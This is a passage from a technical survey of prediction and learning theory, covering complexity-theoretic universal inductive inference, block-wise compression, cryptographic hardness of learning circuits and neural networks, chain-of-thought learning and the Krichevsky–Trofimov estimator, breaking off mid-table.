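The algorithm therefore has an average-case guarantee. If an efficient program first draws the source's secret at random, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and predicts well for almost every secret. But it can be impractically slow for particular sources. For example, a sampler might contain a 1,000-bit table that someone found through a computation far longer than t. The table's depth could be close to 1,000, and extrapolation would then be no faster than exhaustive search.

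The average-case result does not match M's guarantee, which holds for every computable source, including those that cannot be sampled efficiently. One could argue that these sources hardly matter, because nature and ordinary software have no efficient way to produce them.

### A guarantee for every source

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) extends the guarantee to deep sources under a stronger assumption, that some randomized polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of every string. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within t steps. (Levin's Kt penalizes running time instead of limiting it.) For a string x of n bits, the estimate must be at least K(x) and may exceed the time-bounded complexity by at most a constant times log n.

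Under this assumption, a single algorithm predicts every source that an s-bit program can sample in t steps. If the sequence is long enough, its predictions are within ε of the true distribution in all but a fraction δ of rounds. The guarantee still averages over rounds and the source's randomness, but no longer over the choice of source.

The algorithm has two versions, and the first needs the total number of rounds in advance. In the table, n is the number of bits in each symbol, and the example uses s = 1,000, ε = δ = 0.1 and n = 1. The formulas and the example omit constant factors, and the second row also omits logarithmic factors.

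| | Rounds | Example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length known in advance | s/(ε²δ) | 1 million | t to a power proportional to 1/δ |
| Length not needed | s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 100 trillion | Polynomial in t |
| Lower bound for any predictor | s/ε² + s/δ | 110,000 | Unlimited |

The constants matter here as well. The proof for the first version requires at least 17·s/(ε²δ) rounds, or 17 million in the example.

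Part of the lower bound has a simple proof, which uses a program that prints a secret string of s/2 bits and then zeros forever. By the diagonal argument, for every predictor there is a secret that makes all of its first s/2 predictions badly wrong. If at most a fraction δ of predictions may fail, the sequence needs at least s/(2δ) rounds, which is 5,000 in the example. The s/ε² term comes from a classification task that requires that many examples. When δ is a fixed constant, the first version's number of rounds is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

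Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem also implies that if every NP problem were easy on typical inputs, efficient distributional learning would be possible for all samplable sources, with about (s/ε²)·log(1/δ) independent samples. Researchers did not previously know whether that assumption was enough.

### Using earlier blocks as advice

Extrapolating from a long past means sampling from the programs that print all of it, which takes time exponential in the past's depth. For a source with a deep secret, that depth can be about s. The 2025 algorithm avoids this by cutting the sequence into blocks. It gives the earlier blocks to the universal machine as advice, an extra input that every program can read, and considers programs that only have to print the part of the current block seen so far.

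This is easiest to see with very short blocks. If the current block has ten bits so far, the predictor can run random programs with the earlier blocks as advice until one prints those ten bits. That takes a few thousand attempts, up to a constant factor, no matter how many earlier blocks there are.

With unlimited time, the shortest description of a sequence is about as long as the shortest descriptions of its blocks combined, where each block is described using the earlier ones as advice. This is the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity. With a time limit, one-way functions break this rule. For example, if x is 1,000 random bits and f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, the blocks f(x) and x together take about 1,000 bits to describe, because x determines f(x). Described one at a time, f(x) takes about 1,000 bits, and x may take up to 1,000 more even with f(x)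 as advice, because no efficient program can recover x from f(x).

The main technical step in the 2025 paper is a chain rule for Qᵗ, proved under the new assumption. If we describe the blocks one at a time and allow polynomially more running time, the total code length exceeds that of the whole sequence by at most about log t bits per block. A similar rule holds for computational depth.

If the sampler for the earlier source, with s = 1,000 and a million symbols, takes about a million steps, then log₂ t is about 20. Ignoring constants, the algorithm uses s/log₂ t = 50 blocks of 20,000 symbols each. The chain rule adds about 50 × 20 = 1,000 bits, which raises the total redundancy from 1,000 bits to about 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per symbol. A direct extension of earlier proofs would have added about 50² × 20 = 50,000 bits.

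Dividing the sequence into blocks reduces the running time. The whole sequence may have a depth of about 1,000. The chain rule adds another 1,000, but dividing the total among the blocks gives an average depth of only 40. Extrapolating within an average block then takes about 2^40, or a trillion, steps instead of 2^1000. Some blocks are deeper than average, so to be sure of covering 90% of them, the algorithm has to allow for ten times the average depth, which takes about 2^400, or 10^120, steps. This is why 1/δ appears in the exponent of the first version's running time.

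The second version removes 1/δ from the exponent by merging blocks. At least three quarters of the blocks are shallow enough to predict quickly. The algorithm merges neighboring shallow blocks, which at least halves the number of blocks, and repeats the process on the result. After about log₂(1/δ) repetitions, or four when δ is 0.1, all but a fraction δ of the original blocks have been quick to predict at some stage. The right stage for the current block isn't known in advance, so the predictor averages the predictions from all the stages.

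### The status of the assumptions

Nobody has proved or refuted either assumption. Most cryptographers expect one-way functions to exist, which would make both assumptions false. The 2025 assumption is stronger, since it implies that one-way functions do not exist. It would follow if an efficient algorithm could solve every NP problem on typical inputs without ever giving a wrong answer, and therefore also if P = NP.

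The two assumptions differ in how they allow an algorithm to fail. The nonexistence of one-way functions is equivalent to having an efficient algorithm that computes the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of most random strings but may give wrong answers on the rest without warning. The 2025 assumption is equivalent to having an algorithm that may give up on some random strings but never gives a wrong answer. Whether the first kind of algorithm always yields the second is an open question. Hirahara and Nanashima note that extending their average-case result to every source without a stronger assumption would require fundamentally new methods.

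Another open question is whether one-way functions must exist if some NP problems are hard on average. The hypothetical world where such problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist is called Pessiland. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) describe it by how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that correctly labels most examples from an unknown source. Let ℓ be the number of bits of advice needed to sample those examples. Some NP problems are hard on average if and only if estimating the length to within a factor slightly below ℓ is hard on average. One-way functions exist if and only if the estimate is hard on average even to within a factor of a sufficiently large constant times ℓ.

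Closing the gap between these two factors would rule out Pessiland. Although the gap looks small, the researchers say closing it will require new ideas, because their underlying hardness result is already close to the best possible under a standard conjecture.

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some internet cryptography. These weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, so they give little reason to doubt that one-way functions exist.

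A proof that some efficient predictor matches Qᵗ on every samplable source would prove that private-key encryption is impossible. A benchmark that doesn't depend on such a proof needs a narrower class of sources or a weaker standard, such as requiring a predictor to match only other efficient predictors.

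## An efficient predictor that matches every other efficient predictor

A predictor that only has to match other efficient predictors needs no assumption about cryptography. The 2026 revision of Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* describes an explicit family of such predictors that run in polynomial time. If efficient algorithms can predict a source as accurately as we like, members of this family can too. The same theorem shows that these sources are the ones that short, fast programs can compress block by block. The original 2025 version contained only results that depend on an unproven assumption.

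### Prediction and block-by-block compression

In this theorem, a predictor has accuracy ε if its probability for the next bit is within ε of the true probability in all but a fraction ε of cases, where each case is a position and a random past. For example, a predictor with accuracy 0.05 is within 5 percentage points of the true probability in 95% of cases.

To define compression, we cut an N-bit sequence into blocks of n bits. The time-bounded universal distribution assigns each block a probability, given the earlier blocks as advice. The time limit is a fixed power of the advice's length. The block's code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, which is roughly the length of the shortest fast program that prints the block by consulting the earlier ones.

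A source is compressible with slack η if the expected total of these code lengths is at most the source's entropy plus ηN bits. If a source of million-bit sequences has 600,000 bits of entropy, a slack of 0.01 allows an expected total of up to 610,000 bits.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- For every slack above zero, some fixed block length and some polynomial time limit compress the source to within that slack, once N is large enough.
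- For every accuracy above zero, some polynomial-time randomized algorithm predicts the source with that accuracy, once N is large enough.

Earlier theorems that derived prediction from compression covered only restricted models, such as hidden Markov models.

Compressing the whole sequence at once would not be enough. A short, fast program containing the seed can produce a pseudorandom generator's output, but no efficient program can work out the seed from the earlier blocks. If the blocks are much shorter than the seed, encoding each new block therefore takes about as many bits as it contains.

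### How the algorithm predicts a bit

Each member of the family has a fixed block length n and a fixed exponent c for the time limit. To predict the next bit, it takes these steps:

1. Cut the past into blocks of n bits. The last block is usually incomplete.
2. Give the complete blocks to the universal machine as advice. If they contain m bits, set the time limit to m^c steps.
3. Run the machine on random coin flips and compare its output with the bits of the incomplete block.
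4. If the output begins with those bits, predict the bit that comes next in the output. Otherwise, try again with new coin flips.
5. After a set number of failures, which is exponential in n, predict an arbitrary bit.

Suppose the sequence is 010101… and the blocks have eight bits. One random program in eight copies the previous block, and the rest print coin flips. At the start of a block, the algorithm predicts the correct bit with probability 56%. After four bits, most of the coin-flipping programs have failed to match the sequence, and the probability is 85%. After seven bits, it is 97%.

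At the next block, the probability falls back to 56%, because the algorithm keeps no record of which programs did well. It therefore loses about 3 bits on every block, or 0.37 bits per symbol. With 80-bit blocks it would still lose about 3 bits per block, but only 0.04 per symbol. A mixture that carried its weights forward would lose those 3 bits only once.

Forgetting keeps the number of trials from growing with the length of the past, as with the very short blocks described earlier. About 2^n trials are enough, so for a fixed n the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The advice still lets a short program use the whole past, for example by counting how often 1 has followed 0.

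### Why the two conditions are equivalent

For each block, the expected code length minus the block's entropy given the past equals the redundancy of the machine's probabilities. If the source is compressible with slack η, these redundancies add up to at most ηN bits, an average of at most η per bit. As with universal extrapolation, a small average redundancy means that the errors are small at most positions. Hirahara and Nanashima use this argument to show that the algorithm has accuracy η^(1/4) when η is small enough.

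Conversely, arithmetic coding with an accurate predictor produces short codes. The encoder in the proof first mixes the predictor's probabilities with a small share of fair coin flips, so that no bit has probability zero. It then encodes the blocks where the predictor is reliable and stores the others unchanged.

Because the predictor is randomized, the encoder and decoder may estimate slightly different probabilities, and even a small difference can make decoding fail. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes how to address this by shifting each estimate by a small random amount and rounding it to a coarse grid. Two runs with the same shift then almost always produce the same rounded value, and including the shift in the code takes few bits.

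### The cost of an accuracy of 0.05

If the slack is also set to 0.05, the theorem's formula for the shortest block, (1/η)^1.01, gives about 21 bits. That means 2^21, or about two million, trials per prediction, not counting constants that depend on the machine. A computer could manage that if each trial were short.

However, a slack of 0.05 guarantees accuracy only to within 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. This is almost worthless, since a predictor that always answers 50–50 is never off by more than 0.5. The slack also leaves only 21 × 0.05, or about one bit per block, for describing a program, so hardly any source would qualify.

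For an accuracy of 0.05, the proof uses a slack η of 0.05⁴/2, or about three millionths, and blocks of (1/η)² bits, which is about 10^11 bits or 13 gigabytes. Near the end of a block, the limit on the number of trials is at least 2^(10^11), a number with about 30 billion digits. The shortest block the formula allows is about 360,000 bits, but 2^360,000 trials would also be infeasible.

These figures are upper bounds, and a sharper proof could reduce them. Some sources are also much easier than the worst case. If a 30-bit program can print the current block from the earlier ones, about a billion trials are enough, however long the block is. But each trial may take up to m^c steps, which is 10^12 for a million bits of advice and c = 2. With 13-gigabyte blocks, there would be no advice until the first 13 gigabytes had arrived.

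### What "optimal" means

Hirahara and Nanashima call their algorithm optimal because it can predict any source that some other efficient algorithm can predict. This is true of the algorithm as a family of predictors, but which member works depends on the source. The member's time exponent must be large enough for the programs that compress the source, and its accuracy has to be set in advance. By the diagonal argument, no single polynomial-time member can predict every efficiently predictable source.

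The theorem also requires efficient algorithms that reach every accuracy above zero. Suppose nine out of ten bits follow a simple rule, and every tenth bit comes from a pseudorandom generator whose seed grows with N. An efficient predictor can predict the simple bits but not the others, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even for the simple bits. The proof guarantees that a member with blocks of n = 10^11 bits works if a rival has an accuracy of about n^−6, or 10^−66.

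For some sources, an earlier construction already gives a stronger guarantee. If a fixed program can calculate the source's probabilities within the time limit, the mixture that admits programs gradually has bounded total redundancy, so its predictions approach the true probabilities at most positions. The theorem mainly adds the exact condition for efficient prediction, which also covers sources without such a program.

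Accuracy in this sense does not bound log loss, because a predictor can be within one percentage point of the truth and still give probability zero to a symbol that occurs. When turning a learned distribution into a code, Goldberg and colleagues mix it with random guessing to avoid infinite losses.

Mixing helps next-bit predictions only to a degree. Suppose a predictor has an accuracy of 0.05, and we mix it with 50–50 guessing, giving the guessing a 10% weight. The excess loss can still be 0.14 bits at the accurate positions and 4.3 bits at the rest, for an average of up to 0.35 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols, the total could reach 350,000 bits, whereas dominance would keep it below a constant.

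### Comparison with Levin's universal search

Levin's universal search, the basis of the FAST procedure, also competes with an unknown best program. It solves problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Like FAST, it takes up to about 2^L times as long as any L-bit program that finds an answer, plus the time for checking.

Like universal search, the block algorithm relies on random programs and has exponential overhead as a result. But universal search can stop when it finds a correct answer, so it doesn't need a time limit set in advance. A predictor can't check its answers this way, because one observed bit doesn't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Agreement with the current block is only indirect evidence that a program will predict the next bit well, and this evidence is enough only if the source is compressible.

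Both methods would need fewer trials if they drew programs from a better distribution than coin flips. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) considers Levin's guarantees with a language model in place of the universal machine, since language models can encode distributions over programs. In the block algorithm, this would speed up the search if the model gave useful programs higher probability than coin flips do. But the proof would still cover every efficiently predictable source only if the model gave every program some minimum probability.

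Earlier work also studied optimal efficient predictors. The post *bounded solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* proves that a universal one exists for certain estimation problems and uses it to build a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method.

### Longer blocks and higher accuracy

The equivalence holds for predicting single bits, or blocks of fixed length, to constant accuracy. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether it extends to blocks of arbitrary length. Goldberg and colleagues, whose October 2026 survey is the main follow-up, also require the running time to be polynomial in 1/ε.

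In this version of the algorithm, the number of trials grows rapidly as the allowed overhead shrinks. For messages of n bits, describing each block separately adds about log n bits of overhead. To keep the overhead to a fraction ε of the block, the block must have about (log n)/ε bits, and matching it takes about n^(c/ε) trials, where c is an unknown constant. If c is 1, a thousand-bit message with an ε of 0.05 requires 1000^20, or 10^60, trials.

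Generating whole messages requires higher accuracy, because the errors in successive bits can add up. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.1 on a thousand-bit message by adding the errors, the average error per bit must be at most 0.0001.

The survey also applies the equivalence to learning from independent samples. If sequences of samples from an efficiently samplable source are compressible block by block, a polynomial-time learner can produce a next-bit predictor whose average error is no more than a constant chosen in advance. The learner doesn't have to invert one-way functions, so the result is compatible with secure cryptography. Applying the result to a particular source would still require showing that the source is compressible.

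### What a comparison with a neural network would require

Hirahara and Nanashima write that their algorithm is optimal in theory but may be too slow to use, while language models work well in practice but may not be optimal. They attribute the slowness to a large constant from the universal machine. They ask whether one algorithm could have both advantages, and mention a neural architecture that can learn any program of constant size but is not especially good in practice. The calculation above suggests that the block length in the proof is another obstacle, since it already makes the search impossible.

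Goldberg and colleagues agree that the theory does not yet provide guarantees for actual language models. Other researchers have made prediction faster by choosing narrower classes. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) replaces program length with simpler measures of a sequence's complexity. Its predictors come with proven limits on their mistakes, and some run in time only slightly more than proportional to the sequence's length. However, they work only for deterministic sequences.

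To compare a network with the block algorithm by log loss, we would have to choose a time exponent and a block length, run the algorithm many times at each position to turn its sampled bits into probabilities, and mix in some random guessing to avoid infinite losses. Even then, we could not use the theorem to predict the loss at a given length, because it holds only for "large enough" sequences and does not specify how large.

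To compare accuracy instead, we would need the true probability of each next bit, which no one knows for ordinary text. The exact entropy of text is also unknown, so a short code from a network doesn't show how close the text is to being fully compressed. Both can be calculated for some synthetic sources, but then the source's own probabilities are a better benchmark than any predictor in the family.

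## Why good predictors built from circuits or neural networks can be hard to find

A source's own probabilities are a demanding benchmark for a trained network. Even if a small network could calculate them exactly, there may be no efficient way to find that network from data. For many kinds of circuits and networks, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can find a good predictor, even though one exists.

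### Enough data, but no way to use them

Fortnow's cipher example, mentioned earlier, shows the difference. Suppose a source picks a random 128-bit block x, encrypts it with a fixed secret key k, and prints the encrypted block f_k(x) followed by x. Different blocks always have different encryptions, so f_k(x) on its own is uniformly random. A network with the key in its weights loses 128 bits on f_k(x), then decrypts it and loses nothing on x, which averages half a bit per symbol. A network that can't decrypt loses about 256 bits, or one bit per symbol. An efficient training method that always closed this gap would break the cipher.

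Lack of data is not the obstacle. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees random inputs with labels from an unknown function, and must usually find a predictor that labels most new inputs correctly. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives a simple bound on the number of examples. If the unknown function is one of H possibilities, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every possibility that fits

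(ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. With 2^128 possible keys and both ε and δ set to 1%, about 9,300 examples are enough. A polynomial-size circuit has a polynomial-length description, so a polynomial number of examples is enough for circuits too.

The difficulty is finding a function that fits the examples. Trying every key takes up to 2^128 attempts. If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could always find a circuit that fits, so any proof that learning is hard must assume at least that P ≠ NP. In practice, researchers assume more, partly because Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) proved that efficient algorithms could learn all polynomial-size circuits on samplable data if NP problems were easy on typical inputs, even if some inputs remained hard.

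### Pseudorandom functions

The most general hardness result uses pseudorandom functions, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced in the 1980s. A family of these contains one function for each n-bit key, and anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. No efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the function from one that assigns every input an independent coin flip, even if the algorithm can obtain the outputs for inputs it chooses.

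Their construction needs only a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. To calculate the function on an input, we run the generator with the key as the seed. If the first input bit is 0, we keep the left half of the output, and if it is 1, we keep the right half. That half becomes the next seed, and we repeat this for each remaining input bit. A 1,000-bit input takes 1,000 runs of the generator, although the function has 2^1000 possible inputs.

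Suppose an efficient learner could predict such a function with 90% accuracy. We could then use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or completely random. We collect labels, run the learner, and check its predictor on 100 new inputs. If the function is pseudorandom, the predictor gets about 90 right. If the function is random, the earlier labels contain no information about the new ones, and the predictor gets about 50 right. Checking whether the score is at least 75 would almost always tell the two cases apart, but by the definition of a pseudorandom function, no efficient test can do this. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit, even when the inputs are uniformly random and the algorithm can also request labels for inputs it chooses.

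This argument applies even when the learner may output any efficient predictor. Many older hardness results are weaker because they apply only to learners that must output a particular kind of formula. For instance, finding an OR of three ANDs that fits the data is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can learn the same function by writing it as an AND of many small ORs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against confusing the two kinds of result.

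Finding a short program can also be harder than finding a good predictor. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a short program fits certain data, even though solving linear equations easily produces a longer program that fits. A benchmark that requires the shortest efficient program may therefore be infeasible even when the data are easy to predict.

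### Turning a learner into a code-breaker

Kearns and Valiant (1994) found another route from cryptography to learning. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. A learner for the decryption function would break the system. Their argument works with a version of RSA, a widely used public-key method, and small numbers are enough to follow it:

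1. The owner picks two primes, 5 and 11, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, 55. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits. Both primes must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.
2. To encrypt a message x, anyone can cube it and take the remainder after division by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13.
3. The owner uses the primes to calculate a secret exponent, (2 × 4 × 10 + 1)/3 = 27. Raising 13 to the 27th power and taking the remainder gives back 7.
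4. An eavesdropper picks random messages and encrypts them. Each one provides an example of decryption, such as "13 becomes 7", without the secret exponent.
5. The eavesdropper gives these examples to the learner, once for each bit of the message. If messages have 2,000 bits and each bit's predictor is wrong at most once in 20,000 cases, the predictors recover at least 90% of messages completely.

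If no efficient algorithm can undo the cubing without the primes, then none can learn any class of circuits that can perform the decryption.

Decryption with a realistic exponent takes a long chain of multiplications, so this argument covers only deep circuits. Kearns and Valiant extended it to shallow ones by adding repeated squares to the input. For 13, taking remainders after division by 55, these are 13, 13² = 4, 13⁴ = 16, 13⁸ = 36 and 13¹⁶ = 31. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the owner only has to multiply 13, 4, 36 and 31, which again gives 7. Anyone can calculate the squares, so they don't help the eavesdropper. With the squares supplied, a circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically can do the remaining multiplication. Similar arguments apply to finite automata, which read a string using a fixed number of states, and to constant-depth networks of threshold units.

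### Smaller networks and simpler inputs

Later results reduced the size of the network and simplified the inputs. Klivans and Sherstov (2009) used lattice-based encryption and showed that its decryption function reduces to an intersection of halfspaces. A halfspace is the set of inputs on which a weighted sum passes a threshold, so a small network can compute the intersection by using one threshold neuron for each halfspace and checking that all of them are active.

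Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, needed far fewer halfspaces to show that learning is hard. They assumed that some pseudorandom generators are local, meaning that each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. They also showed hardness for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so unusual inputs are not the only reason learning is hard.

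Their method, which Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) describe and improve, turns examples made of bits into Gaussian ones. For each bit, we draw a number from a bell curve centered at zero and set its sign to positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. If the bits are uniformly random, the numbers are exactly Gaussian. A network of ReLU units (which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) can recover the bits from the signs except when a number is very close to zero, because the network's output can't jump there. The construction therefore subtracts a penalty that forces the network's output to 0 when any number is too close to zero. The penalty doesn't depend on the secret function, so we can adjust the labels to match. A learner for Gaussian data would then also learn the original function.

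Chen and colleagues removed a layer from this construction. They assumed that Learning with Rounding is hard, meaning that it is hard to tell the rounded results of a secret linear calculation, done with remainders, from random values. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the hardness result to networks with a single hidden layer by adding a little noise to the labels.

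| Result | Hard to learn | Inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Logarithmic-depth circuits, finite automata, constant-depth threshold networks | Bits, any distribution | Factoring or a related problem is hard |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any constant c > 0 | Bits, any distribution | A problem about short lattice vectors is hard |
| Daniely and Vardi | Intersections of any growing number of halfspaces | Bits, any distribution | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
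| Daniely and Vardi | Networks with three ReLU layers | Gaussian | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Chen and colleagues | Networks with two hidden layers | Gaussian | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| Li and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer | Gaussian, with slightly noisy labels | Approximating short lattice vectors is hard even for quantum computers |

Li and colleagues' result rules out doing even slightly better than always answering with the average label. But they cite an efficient algorithm for learning a single neuron.

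The evidence for these assumptions varies. Chen and colleagues point out that the known link between Learning with Rounding and a better-studied lattice problem holds only when the number of examples is limited, while their theorem needs the assumption to hold for any polynomial number of examples. An earlier series of results relied on a strong assumption about random logic puzzles, but other researchers soon refuted that assumption with an efficient algorithm. Researchers have since reached many of the same conclusions under weaker assumptions.

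### Noisy parity and hidden Markov models

A parity function illustrates the gap between information and computation. Suppose each input has 1,000 random bits, and the label depends on 10 of them, but the learner isn't told which. The label is 1 if an odd number of those 10 bits are 1, except that noise flips it 10% of the time.

There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 bits from 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits of information. A label with 10% noise provides at most 0.53 bits, so about 150 examples suffice in principle. Brute-force search, however, tries all 2.6 × 10^23 sets, which would take more than eight million years at a billion sets per second.

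A partly correct set can't be recognized by its accuracy. A set with nine of the ten right bits matches the labels only half the time, as a random set does, while the correct set matches 90% of the time. Without noise, each example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can efficiently find the secret set from about 1,000 examples. But this method works by adding equations together, and with noise that also combines their errors. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time and the sum of ten 45%, so sums of many equations are soon little better than random guesses.

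With exactly 10 secret bits, plain search takes at most about n^10 steps, which is still polynomial in n. The cryptographic assumption is about secret sets that grow with n.

The same problem can appear in a sequence. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves randomly between hidden states and prints a symbol that depends on the state. Such a model can print 1,000 random bits while tracking the parity of the bits in a secret set of positions, then print a noisy version of that parity and start again. It needs only about 4,000 states to store the position, the parity and the current bit. Mossel and Roch used this kind of construction to show that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as learning noisy parities.

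The effect on average log loss can be tiny. In this example, a predictor with the secret set built in lowers its loss by 0.53 bits on one symbol in every 1,001, or about 0.0005 bits per symbol. This is a thousandth of the difference in the cipher example. A network could therefore fail to learn a source's hidden rule and still be very close to the best possible loss.

Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant (2018) turned this observation into a general bound. If the past provides I bits of information about the future, some predictor that uses only the last ℓ symbols has an average redundancy of at most I/ℓ bits per symbol. For a model with 4,000 hidden states, I is at most 12 bits, so the last 120 symbols are enough for a redundancy of at most 0.1 bits per symbol. But a table of all binary contexts of that length would have about 10^36 entries. They also showed that, for large alphabets, no efficient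 algorithm can learn from much less data than such tables require, assuming that certain random constraint problems are hard.

More recent work shows that detailed feedback does not necessarily make learning easier. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) considers a learner who is told, after each prefix of a string, which symbols could come next. Learning finite automata remains hard under standard assumptions, even if the learner can use a neural network instead of an automaton. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) spreads a noisy parity over many steps of a simple autoregressive model. When no model in the class fits exactly, no efficient learner can always keep its error within a constant factor of the best model's, provided that noisy parities are hard enough to learn.

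### What gradient descent can learn

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. One way to study its limits is through the statistical query model, where a learner sees only approximate averages over the data. Parities are very hard to learn in this model because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half the inputs, so a learner can tell almost nothing from averages about which input bits the parity depends on. Chen and colleagues used parities to prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn all networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs.

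It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which can update the weights after a single example. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) cites this limitation to explain why a bound on all efficient algorithms is still valuable.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, given a polynomial-size network and starting weights designed for that algorithm. The weights serve as memory, and each update carries out part of the calculation. For example, stochastic gradient descent can learn a noise-free parity this way by Gaussian elimination, but gradient descent using slightly noisy gradients averaged over many examples cannot learn parities efficiently.

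This universality has two limits. Stochastic gradient descent can't learn a source that no efficient algorithm can learn. The network's design and starting weights also already contain the algorithm it will imitate, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a standard network with random starting weights.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Some hard problems become easy if the examples include the steps that lead to the answer. Suppose each parity example also lists the running parity of the secret bits after every position. When an input bit is 1, the running parity changes at that position if the bit is secret and stays the same otherwise. Without noise, 20 examples almost always identify all the secret bits, because the chance that any of the 1,000 input bits is 0 in all 20 examples is about one in a thousand. If noise flips each listed value 10% of the time, a majority vote over 200 examples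 still works.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect for models that apply the same next-symbol rule at every step. When the training data include the steps, each step is a separate example of the rule, so an algorithm that can efficiently find a rule to fit such examples can also learn the whole calculation efficiently. The number of training calculations needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps. When the data include only the final answers, it may have to grow in proportion to the number of steps, and learning may be computationally infeasible.

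Even a very simple rule can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) prove this for a single threshold neuron applied repeatedly to its own output. To imitate a circuit with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs, the neuron needs about a million weights and a million steps, up to constant factors. The earlier bound from Joshi and colleagues grows exponentially with the circuit's depth and exceeds 10^30 steps at a depth of 10.

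An efficient algorithm can learn this neuron from complete traces, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn it from final answers alone. Magen and colleagues trained a single ReLU neuron to imitate a network that classifies small images. The neuron agreed with the network on about 99% of test images, but its training data included the network's internal values.

These results don't threaten encryption. In the RSA example, a trace of the decryption of 13 would list the running products 13, 52, 52, 2 and 7. The repeated 52 shows that the owner skipped 13⁴, and the full trace reveals the secret exponent, 27. But an eavesdropper can't produce such a trace without already knowing the exponent.

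Real training data may also mix several ways of reaching the same answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) examines how such mixtures affect learning, including cases where learning remains hard because no single trace contains enough information.

### Do natural data contain hidden keys?

These hardness results are less of a concern for ordinary text, which is not the output of a cipher. The theorems show that no efficient method works for every source in a class, but *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that they don't show that practical networks are unlearnable. Text also contains many worked solutions and explanations, which sometimes supply the steps that make learning easier. Efficient algorithms exist for networks with one hidden layer under extra conditions, for example when no neuron's weights are a combination of the other neurons' weights.

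Almost every function built from a randomly chosen key is hard to learn, because cryptography needs almost every such key to be secure. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) calls these lower bounds "stronger than necessary" because they make learning hard on average over the possible functions. Daniely and Vardi also proved earlier that learning can be hard when a small network's weights come from a natural random distribution, without anyone placing a message in them. Simple inputs and random weights therefore do not guarantee that learning is easy. A guarantee for text would need a precise property that excludes hidden keys, and it is not clear what that property would be.

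For language models, the theorems mainly limit what we can conclude from a network's expressive power. Even if a transformer can provably represent a source, or carry out any efficient computation, training may not find the right weights. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient training method can find them for every source, even with more data or a different architecture.

The theorems can't be used to calculate how far a particular language model is from the best possible loss on English, because they give no figure for any real text and most apply only as the size of the secret grows. On synthetic data, a gap between a network and the informed predictor is easier to interpret if some efficient algorithm can learn the source. If a network fails on a noise-free parity, for example, better training is possible, because Gaussian elimination learns the parity efficiently. On the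 cipher, however, the informed predictor's loss is not a realistic target.

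## Parametric families: mixtures that can be computed and the half-k-log-n cost

The obstacles in the last few sections arise for broad classes of source. For narrower classes, such as coins of unknown bias, a mixture over infinitely many sources reduces to a short formula that is easy to compute. The mixture's extra loss is also known almost exactly, at about ½ log₂ n bits per unknown parameter over n symbols. This rule fails for neural networks, and researchers have tried to repair it in two ways.

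### Coin flips

A parametric family is a set of sources that differ only in the values of k numbers, called parameters. Coins have one parameter, the probability of a 1. Since that probability can be any number from 0 to 1, the mixture is an integral with a prior density instead of a sum with weights.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule comes from a prior that gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) states it in a form that needs only two counts. After n flips, b of them 1s,

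probability of a 1 = (b + ½)/(n + 1).

On the string 11011101, the rule gives these probabilities to the symbols that occur:

| Symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
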